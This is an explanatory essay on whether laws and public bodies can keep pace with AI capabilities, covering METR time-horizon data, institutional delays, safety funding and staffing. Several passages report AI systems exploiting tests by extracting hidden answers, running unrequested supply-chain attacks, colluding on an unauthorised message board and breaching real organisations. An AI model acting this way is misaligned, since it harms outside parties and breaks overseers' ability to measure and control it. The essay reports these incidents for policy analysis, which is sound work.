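# The race between institutions and AI capabilities, and what it implies for choosing work

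## What does it mean to say that institutions are in a race with AI?

AI systems have become much more capable within a few years, and many people who work on AI safety doubt that laws, public agencies and shared ways of establishing facts are improving fast enough to manage them. They often describe the situation as a race between institutions and AI. Someone deciding whether to study machine learning, draft legislation or fund a statistics office will choose differently depending on who they think is competing with whom and what happens to the loser.

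*The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up* (2016) gives an early, compact version of the idea. Its author, Max Tegmark, is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme technological risks. He describes a race between the growing power of technology and the growing wisdom with which people manage it. In his account, power compounds because each breakthrough helps engineers make the next one. Wisdom has mostly come from mistakes: people had fire before they had fire extinguishers, and cars before they had seat belts and airbags. That lag was tolerable because wisdom caught up when people needed it. Tegmark worries less about the length of the lag than about the damage it could do, because the first mistake with nuclear weapons, synthetic biology or future strong AI could leave nobody in a position to learn from it.

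Tegmark's "wisdom" includes technical research as well as laws and public bodies. He blames a bad Nash equilibrium for slow action on climate change and several near misses with nuclear war. In such an equilibrium, no party can do better by changing only its own conduct, although everyone would do better by cooperating. He wants the social sciences to help design better incentives. But the progress he celebrates from 2015 is technical, as large numbers of AI researchers had by then started working on how to keep future systems beneficial.

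### Older versions of the idea

Lawyers had the same worry before AI was their main concern. They call it the pacing problem, which is also the subtitle of the book *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). In a chapter called *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), the legal scholar Gary Marchant argued that technologies are accelerating while legal mechanisms are, if anything, slowing down, because legislatures are prone to gridlock, rulemaking has become slow and rigid, and courts take years. This leaves some technologies under outdated rules and others without any meaningful rules. In the 2001 Microsoft antitrust case, for example, a US appeals court noted how hard it was to judge conduct that was already six years old in an industry where six years is a very long time.

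The pacing problem is a mismatch between how fast a technology changes and how fast the law adapts. It doesn't require an opponent, since the law could fall behind even a technology that everybody likes. Whether this mismatch exists for AI, and how large it is, are empirical questions.

Economists have a version with numbers attached. Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020), in *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*, credit the idea to the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen (1974), who wrote *Substitution of Graduate by Other Labour*. New technology raises employers' demand for educated workers, while schools and colleges raise the supply. The gap between the two shows up in the college wage premium, the extra pay that graduates earn over people who stopped at high school. In simplified notation:

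ln(w_S / w_U) = (1/σ) × [D − ln(L_S / L_U)]

Here w_S and w_U are the wages of college-educated and other workers, L_S and L_U are the quantities of each kind of labour, D is the relative demand for graduates that technology creates, and σ measures how easily employers can swap one kind of worker for the other. Autor and colleagues estimate σ at about 1.62, so a 10 percent rise in the relative supply of graduates lowers their wage premium by around 6 percent.

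*The Race between Education and Technology* (Goldin and Katz, 2007) uses this framework to explain most of a century of American wages. Between 1915 and 1940, the relative supply of college workers grew by 3.19 percent a year and demand by 2.27 percent, so the college wage premium fell. Education stayed ahead until about 1980. Then supply grew more slowly, and by 2005 the premium had risen by 23 percent. Goldin and Katz calculate that the premium would have fallen if supply had kept growing at its 1960–1980 rate.

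Two features of this older race are useful for thinking about AI. First, in Goldin and Katz's account, the good outcome is that neither side wins, skills and the demand for them grow together, and prosperity is widely shared. Second, economists can measure the race, because supply and demand are both quantities of graduate labour and a market price reflects the gap between them. No price measures the gap between AI and institutions, which is one reason arguments over who is ahead are so hard to settle. Even with a price to measure the gap, the economists' model has needed revision. According to Autor and colleagues, rising returns to education explain 75 percent of the growth in US wage inequality from 1980 to 2000, but only 38 percent from 2000 to 2017.

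### The kinds of work

People in this debate use several words loosely, so this section ties each one to a specific kind of work. Many of the examples below come from essays by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He writes about nearly all of these kinds of work, and his company has a commercial stake in most of them.

*Capabilities* are what AI systems can do, and capabilities work extends them. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that within four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The engineers who trained those models with ever more computing power were doing capabilities work.

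*Technical safety* is research and engineering meant to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not. One branch is interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a model. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), describes an exercise in which a "red team" planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several "blue teams" tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

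*Governance* means the laws, agencies, standards, agreements and company rules that steer how people build and use AI. The campaign for SB 53, a California transparency law that Anthropic supported in 2025, was governance work. Such laws require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents. Amodei now wants to go further and require third-party testing of large models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three.

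*Epistemics* is how well people and organisations form accurate beliefs and act on them, together with the tools and practices that help. One example is measuring AI's effects on jobs. Anthropic publishes an Economic Index of how people use Claude, but governments hold kinds of data that no company has, and Amodei urges them to expand their statistics to track displaced workers. A legislature that wants to help those workers can do little without such data.

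*Institutional readiness* is how well institutions can notice, understand and manage what current AI systems make possible. For example, a drug candidate typically takes seven or eight years to pass through the regulatory pipeline in the United States or Europe. If AI produces many more candidates, regulators could face a backlog. A regulator could decide now what evidence it would need to accept, say, an AI prediction of toxicity in place of some animal tests, so that it can adopt the method quickly once it works. In this case, a readier institution would let more technology through.

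### Three contests under one word

With these terms in hand, it is possible to see that "the AI race" refers to at least three different contests.

*Institutions against capabilities* is the contest closest to the pacing problem. Amodei compares it to the scene in *The Lord of the Rings* where two hobbits try to rouse Treebeard, a tree-like creature who needs a day to say hello. He writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for systems with very high general ability.

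The race between *safety research and capabilities research* takes place mostly among scientists and engineers, often inside a single company. The worry is that developers will learn to build very powerful systems before anyone learns to check or control them. Even a fast legislature could lose this race, because it cannot require a test that nobody has invented.

The race in newspaper headlines is between AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or between states, such as the United States and China. Each competitor wants to build more capable AI before the others do.

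Amodei's essay on interpretability uses the idea of a race in three ways. He writes that "we are thus in a race between interpretability and model intelligence", which is safety research against capabilities research. He also recommends disclosure rules that would foster a "race to the top", in which companies compete to look responsible. Then he argues for export controls on chips to China, which could give democracies a lead of one or two years. They could use part of that lead to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. He therefore treats a lead in the race between states as a way to give safety research time to catch up with capabilities research.

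That reasoning may be sound, though export controls would also hold back Chinese competitors of Amodei's own company. But a reader who keeps only the slogan "win the race" could take it as a reason either to speed up AI development or to slow it down. A developer that has fallen behind a rival would train stronger models sooner, while a safety researcher who has fallen behind those models might ask the developer to wait. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* summarized a later essay of his as saying that democracies must move fast to outpace autocracies, yet carefully to avoid catastrophe.

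Other writers make the same shift. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, titled a memo in favour of safety research *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*. The title presents the research as part of the rivalry between states.

### How much of this is a race?

A literal race has a shared course, a finish line, a winner, and runners who want the same prize. The three contests resemble a literal race to very different degrees.

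| Contest | Runners after one prize? | Shared course? | Finish line? | Winner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions against capabilities | No. Public bodies on one side, a property of machines on the other | No common unit of progress | No agreement | Nobody. The good outcome is keeping pace |
| Safety research against capabilities research | No, though the two may want the same staff, money and chips | In part: both work on the same models | A deadline, on some accounts | Everyone, if safety methods arrive in time |
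| Developers or states against one another | Yes: named companies and countries | Largely: more capable models | Unclear what counts as arriving | Perhaps the first to arrive, perhaps nobody |

Only the rivalry among developers or states looks much like a race, and even that has no clear finish line. Institutions and AI capabilities are hardly competitors, since they don't pursue the same goal, and a parliament loses nothing merely because a model has improved at chemistry. The same people can also work on both. Anthropic trains frontier models, studies how to look inside them, and helped to pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, its chief executive called for slower progress on capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up" (Amodei, 2026). That request would be odd coming from a competitor in a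 race, but it makes sense for someone who wants both the technology and the protection.

People disagree most about whether the race has a finish line. Tegmark thinks it does, because humanity either wins and lets life flourish for billions of years, or loses and goes extinct. Amodei seems to think so too, since he cares whether researchers solve interpretability before powerful AI arrives. In 2025 he expected interpretability to become a reliable way of diagnosing even very advanced models within five to ten years, but thought powerful AI might come as early as 2026 or 2027. But he adds that solving interpretability in time is "not an all-or-nothing matter", because every advance improves the odds somewhat. That sounds more like the wage premium, where the contest never ends and a smaller gap is better in any year. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei uses an image with an end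 but no winner, a "rite of passage" that tests whether social, political and technological systems are mature enough to handle great power.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether the harm can be undone. If a single failure could be permanent, protection has to exist before the system that could cause it, and "deadline" is a fair description. The gap's size and duration matter more than any one date if societies can recover and learn, as they did with cars. Both can be true of different dangers. Amodei treats cyber risks as already present, expects that biological risks may soon follow, and thinks serious risks from AI systems acting on their own may come soon after. On that view there are several deadlines, some already past, and an institution that missed one would still have good reason to prepare for the next.

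Three disputes remain after the metaphor is broken into its parts. The first is whether the kinds of work compete. They may draw on the same talent and money, but they may also help each other. In 2025 Amodei opposed a legal mandate for interpretability tests because the science was too young for anyone to know what the law should require, which suggests that some governance has to wait for technical safety. The second is how to compare extra effort across fields. The best place for the next researcher or dollar is where it would do the most good, given what others are already doing, and that may not be the field that lags. The third is whether talk of races and opponents misleads those who use it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), agrees with Amodei about export controls but doubts that an "aggressively adversarial framing" will lead to good outcomes.

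## Are institutions falling behind AI capabilities?

Whether institutions are falling behind depends on how quickly AI systems improve and how long public bodies take to respond. METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of AI progress. Nobody publishes an equivalent measure for institutions, but the gaps between the dates of laws, incidents and test reports can serve as a substitute.

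### How fast capabilities are growing

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's measure of AI ability, the 50% time horizon. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks and times them. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a human needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

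A two-hour horizon describes a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human. The model usually finishes much sooner. Its odds of success also vary from one two-hour task to another, rather than being even on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that tracks these estimates, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

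Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the doubling time with a larger set of tasks. It was still seven months over the whole period, but only 89 days for models since 2024. Later estimates are around four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), using the task length at which models succeed 80 percent of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) also gives about four months.

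These figures make a large difference to a slow legislature. Suppose a law takes two years to pass. Over that time the horizon grows by a factor of

2^(24 / doubling time in months)

Over two years, a seven-month doubling time gives about 11-fold growth, a four-month doubling time gives 64-fold, and the 89-day figure would give nearly 300-fold. On METR's larger task set, GPT-5's time horizon is 214 minutes. From there, 11-fold growth leads to tasks of about 38 hours, roughly a working week, and 64-fold growth leads to 228 hours, nearly six working weeks. Legislators who began work when GPT-5 came out could face very different systems by the time they finish, depending on which doubling time holds.

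The trend is more reliable than any single point on it. The January revision raised GPT-5's estimate by 55 percent, although the model had not changed. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the revised tasks and random noise between runs, and in small part to its new testing software. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. This changed the doubling times by less than 10 percent, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

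METR is also running out of hard tasks. Since May 2026, its tracker has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task set. In the January version, METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks it expected to take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. Cheating also makes measurement harder. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the testers treated runs in which the model exploited the test, for example by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

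In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Progress was uneven. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, likewise found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

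Estimates are lower still for everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used company data to estimate the length of real tasks that AI models can complete 80 percent of the time. He got about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to correct for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

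But progress slower than the chart shows can still be fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that its agents (AI systems that carry out a series of actions with tools) succeeded on 23 percent of research tasks of two to four hours in March and 46 percent in October. The pace may be rising too. METR's staff examined internal data at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported their estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Naam points to an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.

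### Why a longer task is not a more dangerous one

A 64-fold longer horizon doesn't make a system 64 times as dangerous, or even as useful. A model can produce a damaging fake video in a short time, while a month-long rewrite of accounting software may hurt nobody.

Equal multiples are not equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

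Horizons also vary widely by type of task. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight than for software, according to one of the original work's main authors, writing for METR (2026). The horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. A software horizon therefore gives little direct information about, say, laboratory work with a virus.

The horizon's 50 percent success threshold also doesn't suit every use. The same author notes that some jobs are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98 percent of the time. A hospital can't hand over prescriptions to a system that fails half the time, so the horizon can overstate what the hospital can delegate. It can also understate what an attacker can attempt, because an attacker who can easily try again may accept a much lower success rate.

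Finally, danger depends on what a system does without being asked. The UK institute tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation before release, with OpenAI's cyber-misuse filters switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches targets through software they rely on, even though nobody had requested the attack and its targets were out of bounds. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 percent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Regulators would learn more about danger from that comparison than from either model's time horizon.

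### How fast institutions move

Institutional speed varies at least as much as AI capability does. The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Case | Start | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Proposal, April 2021 | Duties due August 2026, now December 2027; for AI built into regulated products, August 2028 | Over 6½ years; over 7 for products |
| EU postponement of those duties | Proposal, November 2025 | In force 27 July 2026 | 8 months |
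| New York's RAISE Act | Legislature passed it, June 2025 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | About 18 months |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits still to come | Audits start in 2028 | At least a year more |
| OpenAI agent's access to a Medicare portal | June 2026 | Government learned of it later | Months |
| Anthropic models' breaches of three organisations | From April 2026 | Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July | About 3 months |
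| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July | 5 and 9 days |
| UK tests of GPT-6 Astra | Rollout began 3 September 2026 | Findings out on 28 September | 25 days |

The EU's AI Act best fits the image of slow law. Its high-risk duties cover AI in areas such as hiring, credit and education. The EU has postponed these duties by 16 months for most such systems, according to the dates in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In that time, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow 16-fold if it doubled every four months, or about fivefold if it doubled every seven. Yet the EU agreed on the delay in only eight months, so it can legislate fairly quickly when enough governments and companies want the same thing.

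The EU also adapted its AI Act during the negotiations. The 2021 proposal predated ChatGPT and had no chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators added one, and its duties began to apply in August 2025, well before those for high-risk systems.

A faster response from institutions doesn't guarantee a better result. *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) compares responses to deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and videos made with AI. China passed rules against them in 2022, but officials often applied the rules poorly. In the United States, a 2024 study found that social media platforms removed deepfakes reported as copyright infringement but left up those reported as privacy violations. American law had a fast procedure for copyright complaints but gave platforms no reason to act on privacy complaints.

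Nagar and Eaves attribute part of the lag to the technical advice many governments receive, which may be months or even years behind the frontier. Their own May 2026 article gives METR's doubling time as seven months, although in January METR had published its figure of 89 days for recent models. Seven months is still correct for the full period, but a reader planning for 2028 would also want the 89-day figure.

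### Capacity or announcements?

The bottom row of the table is the best evidence that public bodies can keep up. The UK institute tested Astra before release, and its findings came out less than four weeks after the rollout began. Other testers rely on its work too, and in January METR moved its evaluations to Inspect, the institute's open-source testing software. The institute has staff, tools and access to unreleased models, but it has no legal power to stop a release. It depends on developers' cooperation for early access, and the UK government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI that might change this.

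METR's work at Anthropic has a similar weakness. Over eleven weeks, its evaluators had access to information about training and computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff, and they published their conclusions a week after they finished. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said this was to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, and METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk. Still, outsiders, including any legislator who wanted to base a rule on those conclusions, have to take them largely on trust.

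Two agreements from September 2026 are harder to count as institutional capacity. After a summit between the two countries' presidents, the United States announced that it and China would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The channel's usefulness depends on whether officials on both sides have agreed on what counts as an incident and will report incidents even when doing so embarrasses them, and it could be years before anyone finds out.

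Four days later, President Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026).

In November, OpenAI followed up by publishing internal figures on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and proposing it as a common yardstick for safety standards. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that chief executive Sam Altman tied the proposal to the accord, under which the companies had agreed to establish standards. Mowshowitz welcomes the disclosure but objects that perplexity misses everything a model learns after its first stage of training and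 is hard to compare across companies. Two months after the ceremony, the participants had a serious proposal for what to measure, but they were still some way from a measurement that triggers an obligation. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI had also begun to let in outside evaluators in at least some form.

Voluntary rules can also disappear quickly. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause developing more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic added public roadmaps and risk reports, and it did suspend some higher-risk training for several weeks that summer. But the promise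 had been one of the few commitments designed to make the speed of capabilities work depend on the state of the safeguards, and the company could withdraw it without asking a legislature or a regulator.

### Is adoption the clock that matters?

A more basic objection is that all these comparisons time the wrong event. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between the invention of a method, the products that companies build on it, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. They argue that AI affects society mainly through adoption, which is limited by how quickly people and organisations can change. Factory owners needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and production lines around them. Adoption is slower still where mistakes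 have serious consequences, as in medicine, partly because rules already apply. If this is right, regulators have much more time than METR's chart suggests.

US data give the argument some support. On the same Census Bureau question, the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). That is growth of a little over a fifth, while the task horizon would have quadrupled at a four-month doubling time. The comparison is rough, since a share of firms can't exceed 100 percent and the question doesn't measure how heavily each firm uses AI. Even so, for harms that grow with use, such as lost jobs or biased loan decisions, the slower growth rate is closer to what a labour ministry or bank supervisor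 has to manage.

The incidents of 2026 are a harder test because the harm came from agents still under evaluation and didn't depend on customers adopting a product. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigators reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Anthropic's models breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. One of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

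Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of AI companies, draw a different lesson from the hacking incidents. Their commentary in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, *主張：「超知能」近づく？* (2026), argues that the incidents reveal inadequate security, and that talk of "rogue models" shifts the blame from companies to their products. They have a point about responsibility. Their view also makes the institutional task look more manageable, because a rule requiring developers to isolate dangerous tests properly doesn't need rewriting each time the task horizon doubles. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this too, since they favour making society more resilient over trying to predict each new capability.

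Such rules work only if somebody outside the company finds out in time, and institutions did badly at this. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. The government didn't hear about the Medicare portal incident for months. New York's law will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, which would be a great improvement if it covers cases like these, but it wasn't yet in force. In these cases, the lack of a duty to report promptly was a bigger problem for public bodies than models outgrowing the law.

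Slow adoption can even add to the danger when the technology being adopted is a protection. In early December, three US security bodies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. The US government and eight technology companies also urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The reason for the warnings was still unclear when Mowshowitz reported them. But a single group with a new way to break encryption can do damage immediately, before every bank, hospital and public agency that relies on the old methods has replaced them.

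## Does work on institutions compete with technical safety and capabilities work?

Whether two projects compete for inputs such as money and staff is a separate question from whether the success of one makes the other less valuable. Suppose a mathematician designs a new encryption method and an official persuades hospitals to install it. They are rivals if they both apply to a foundation that can fund only one of them. But patients' records become safer only if both succeed, so each makes the other's work more valuable. Other projects draw on separate budgets, but the success of one leaves little need for the other.

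### Money

Philanthropists pay for much of the AI safety work done outside companies, and their spending is growing quickly. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the field's largest funder committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

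Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers 13 funders, including some that fund governance work. Together they gave about $570 million in 2025 and are expected to give $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals are rough because some money is counted twice and several entries are guesses. For example, the 2026 total includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which by November hadn't published a list of its grants for "AI resilience".

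These totals don't separate technical safety from governance or epistemics, but the individual commitments that Coefficient Giving and Manifund describe give some idea of the proportions.

| Commitment | Amount | Mostly for |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving to Resolution, a new research organisation | $160 million | Technical safety |
| Coefficient Giving to Redwood Research | Over $70 million for two years | Technical safety |
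| Coefficient Giving to Epoch AI | $68 million for three years | Epistemics: data on AI progress and its economic effects |
| Astralis Foundation, all grants planned for 2026 | About $100 million | Safety and governance capacity in Europe and Asia, international cooperation |
| The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project | Over £27 million | Technical safety, with public, company and charitable money |
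| Nvidia to UK research on the safety and security of AI agents | Computing power worth $250 million over five years | Technical safety |

So governance and epistemics get substantial funding, though the largest single grant went to technical research. Governments also fund governance work directly by paying regulators and testers.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. That is around 390 times the 13 funders' expected giving to AI safety. The comparison somewhat overstates spending on capabilities, since the same data centres also serve customers and run ordinary cloud software. Still, the gap is so large that charitable money for institutions takes almost nothing away from capabilities work.

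Governance might still produce rules that cost developers money. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* paraphrases an estimate by the blogger Scott Alexander that safety regulation adds at most 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training a model. On a billion-dollar training run, that's at most $10 million to $20 million. A rule that also delayed a release would cost more, because the developer would lose sales during the delay.

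Governance and technical safety compete for philanthropic funding. A fixed budget would force funders to choose between them, but this budget has roughly tripled in a year and may grow further. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) cites an estimate of $37 billion to $100 billion a year in potential new philanthropic spending, though for purposes much broader than AI safety.

People who can decide where the money should go are scarcer than the money itself. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, estimates that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year and possibly more than $100 million. Recruitment posts may exaggerate the importance of the jobs they advertise, but Coefficient Giving also says staff time is the main thing stopping it from doing more. A grantmaker who spends a month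 vetting an interpretability laboratory can't spend it finding someone to build better labour statistics, so the two fields compete for grantmakers' time even when there is enough money for both.

### People, computing power and political attention

Skilled people are scarcer than money. Bloomberg's Parmy Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the leading developers' safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives her estimate as roughly 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent, with about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Mentat objects that the count has no clear definition of safety work. An engineer who spends half the week on safeguards could count as one person or as none.

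By a rough count, if the four companies doubled their safety staff by moving people from other jobs, the rest of their workforce would shrink by only about 3.5 percent. Many of those other employees couldn't make the switch, and not all of them do capabilities work. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs rose from 17 to 31 percent of open positions at Anthropic within a year, and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI. Many of the new positions were for technical staff who help clients use AI, so safety teams are competing for engineers with the sales department as well as with the researchers who train new models.

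Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a direct reallocation of staff. In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. The company then moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The effort began before that summer's hacking incidents, although Anthropic did not publish this account until 31 August.

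During those months, security work clearly competed with product work, because an engineer securing a server was not building a feature. The transfer was temporary, and part of it went to reliability, which customers would pay for anyway. Anthropic says the push missed evaluations, especially those run by outside testers, and its models broke into three organisations during such tests.

Governance and technical safety compete less for people, because most people who work in one field can't do the other's work. A legislative aide who knows how to get an amendment through committee can rarely run machine-learning experiments. The two fields compete most for the few people who can do both. Government institutes that test frontier models and standards bodies that decide what counts as an adequate test both need researchers whom AI companies would also like to hire.

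Funders can also bring new people into both fields. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, offers grants of up to $200,000 to people who change careers, according to Manifund. If such schemes work, governance may recruit researchers from law firms and technical safety may recruit them from mathematics departments, without either field drawing people from the other.

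Competition for computing power is almost entirely between technical safety and capabilities work. A chip running an interpretability experiment can't train a larger model at the same time, whereas a person drafting an incident-reporting law hardly needs chips. Safety researchers outside companies are under pressure from the scale of companies' spending. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the growth of Anthropic's spending on computing power at fourfold a year. Nvidia's gift to UK researchers averages $50 million a year, so it would have to grow quickly to stay the same size relative to such spending. Governance work may need more computing power later if AI systems do much of the work of institutions.

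Governance proposals compete for political attention mainly with one another. Manifund lists the restrictions on AI that Jaan Tallinn, a major donor, wants to support: certification of data centres, speed limits, liability laws, labelling requirements, veto committees and off-switches. Each would need time from much the same legislators and officials, who also have to deal with data-centre permits and export controls. Technical researchers need less of their time, at least until they seek public funds or a legal right to examine a company's models. The amount of political attention isn't fixed, though, and a serious incident can increase it overnight.

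### When one kind of success depends on another

Suppose a particular danger calls for both a technical solution, which has an 80% chance of being adequate, and institutions, which have a 30% chance. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that one side's success doesn't affect the other's chances.

If safety requires both a technical solution and good institutions, the chance of a good outcome is 0.8 × 0.3, or 24 percent. Raising the institutional probability by ten points makes it 0.8 × 0.4, or 32 percent, a gain of eight points. Raising the technical probability by ten points instead makes it 0.9 × 0.3, or 27 percent, a gain of three points. Improving institutions helps more here because a technical solution will probably exist.

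If success on either the technical or the institutional side is enough, the outcome is bad only when both fail. With a 20 percent chance of technical failure and a 70 percent chance of institutional failure, the chance of a good outcome is 1 − (0.2 × 0.7), or 86 percent. Adding ten points to the chance of institutional success raises it to 88 percent, while adding ten to the chance of technical success raises it to 93 percent.

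| | Both needed | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good outcome at the start | 24% | 86% |
| Gain from ten more points on institutions | 8 points | 2 points |
| Gain from ten more points on the technical side | 3 points | 7 points |

In economists' terms, technical safety work and institutional work are complements when safety requires both to succeed, and substitutes when either is enough. If the probability that technical work succeeds rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the value of improving institutions changes. Where safety requires both, raising the probability that institutions succeed by ten percentage points now increases the chance of safety by nine points instead of eight. Where either is enough, the same improvement increases it by one point instead of two. Technical progress therefore strengthens the case for governance work when both are needed and weakens it when either is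 enough.

So the field with the lower probability isn't necessarily the better one to work in. If dangers were split evenly between the two types, raising either probability by ten percentage points would raise the average by five. The example also ignores the resources needed for each gain, and ten points may take far fewer on one side than on the other.

Testing for dangerous capabilities seems to need both technical and institutional work. The UK institute tested GPT-6 Astra before release but had no power to keep it off the market. A better test would be of limited use unless someone had to act on the result, and a law requiring action couldn't work without a test. Technical work that makes an AI follow its owner's instructions perfectly is likewise good only if laws and courts constrain what the owner may do with it.

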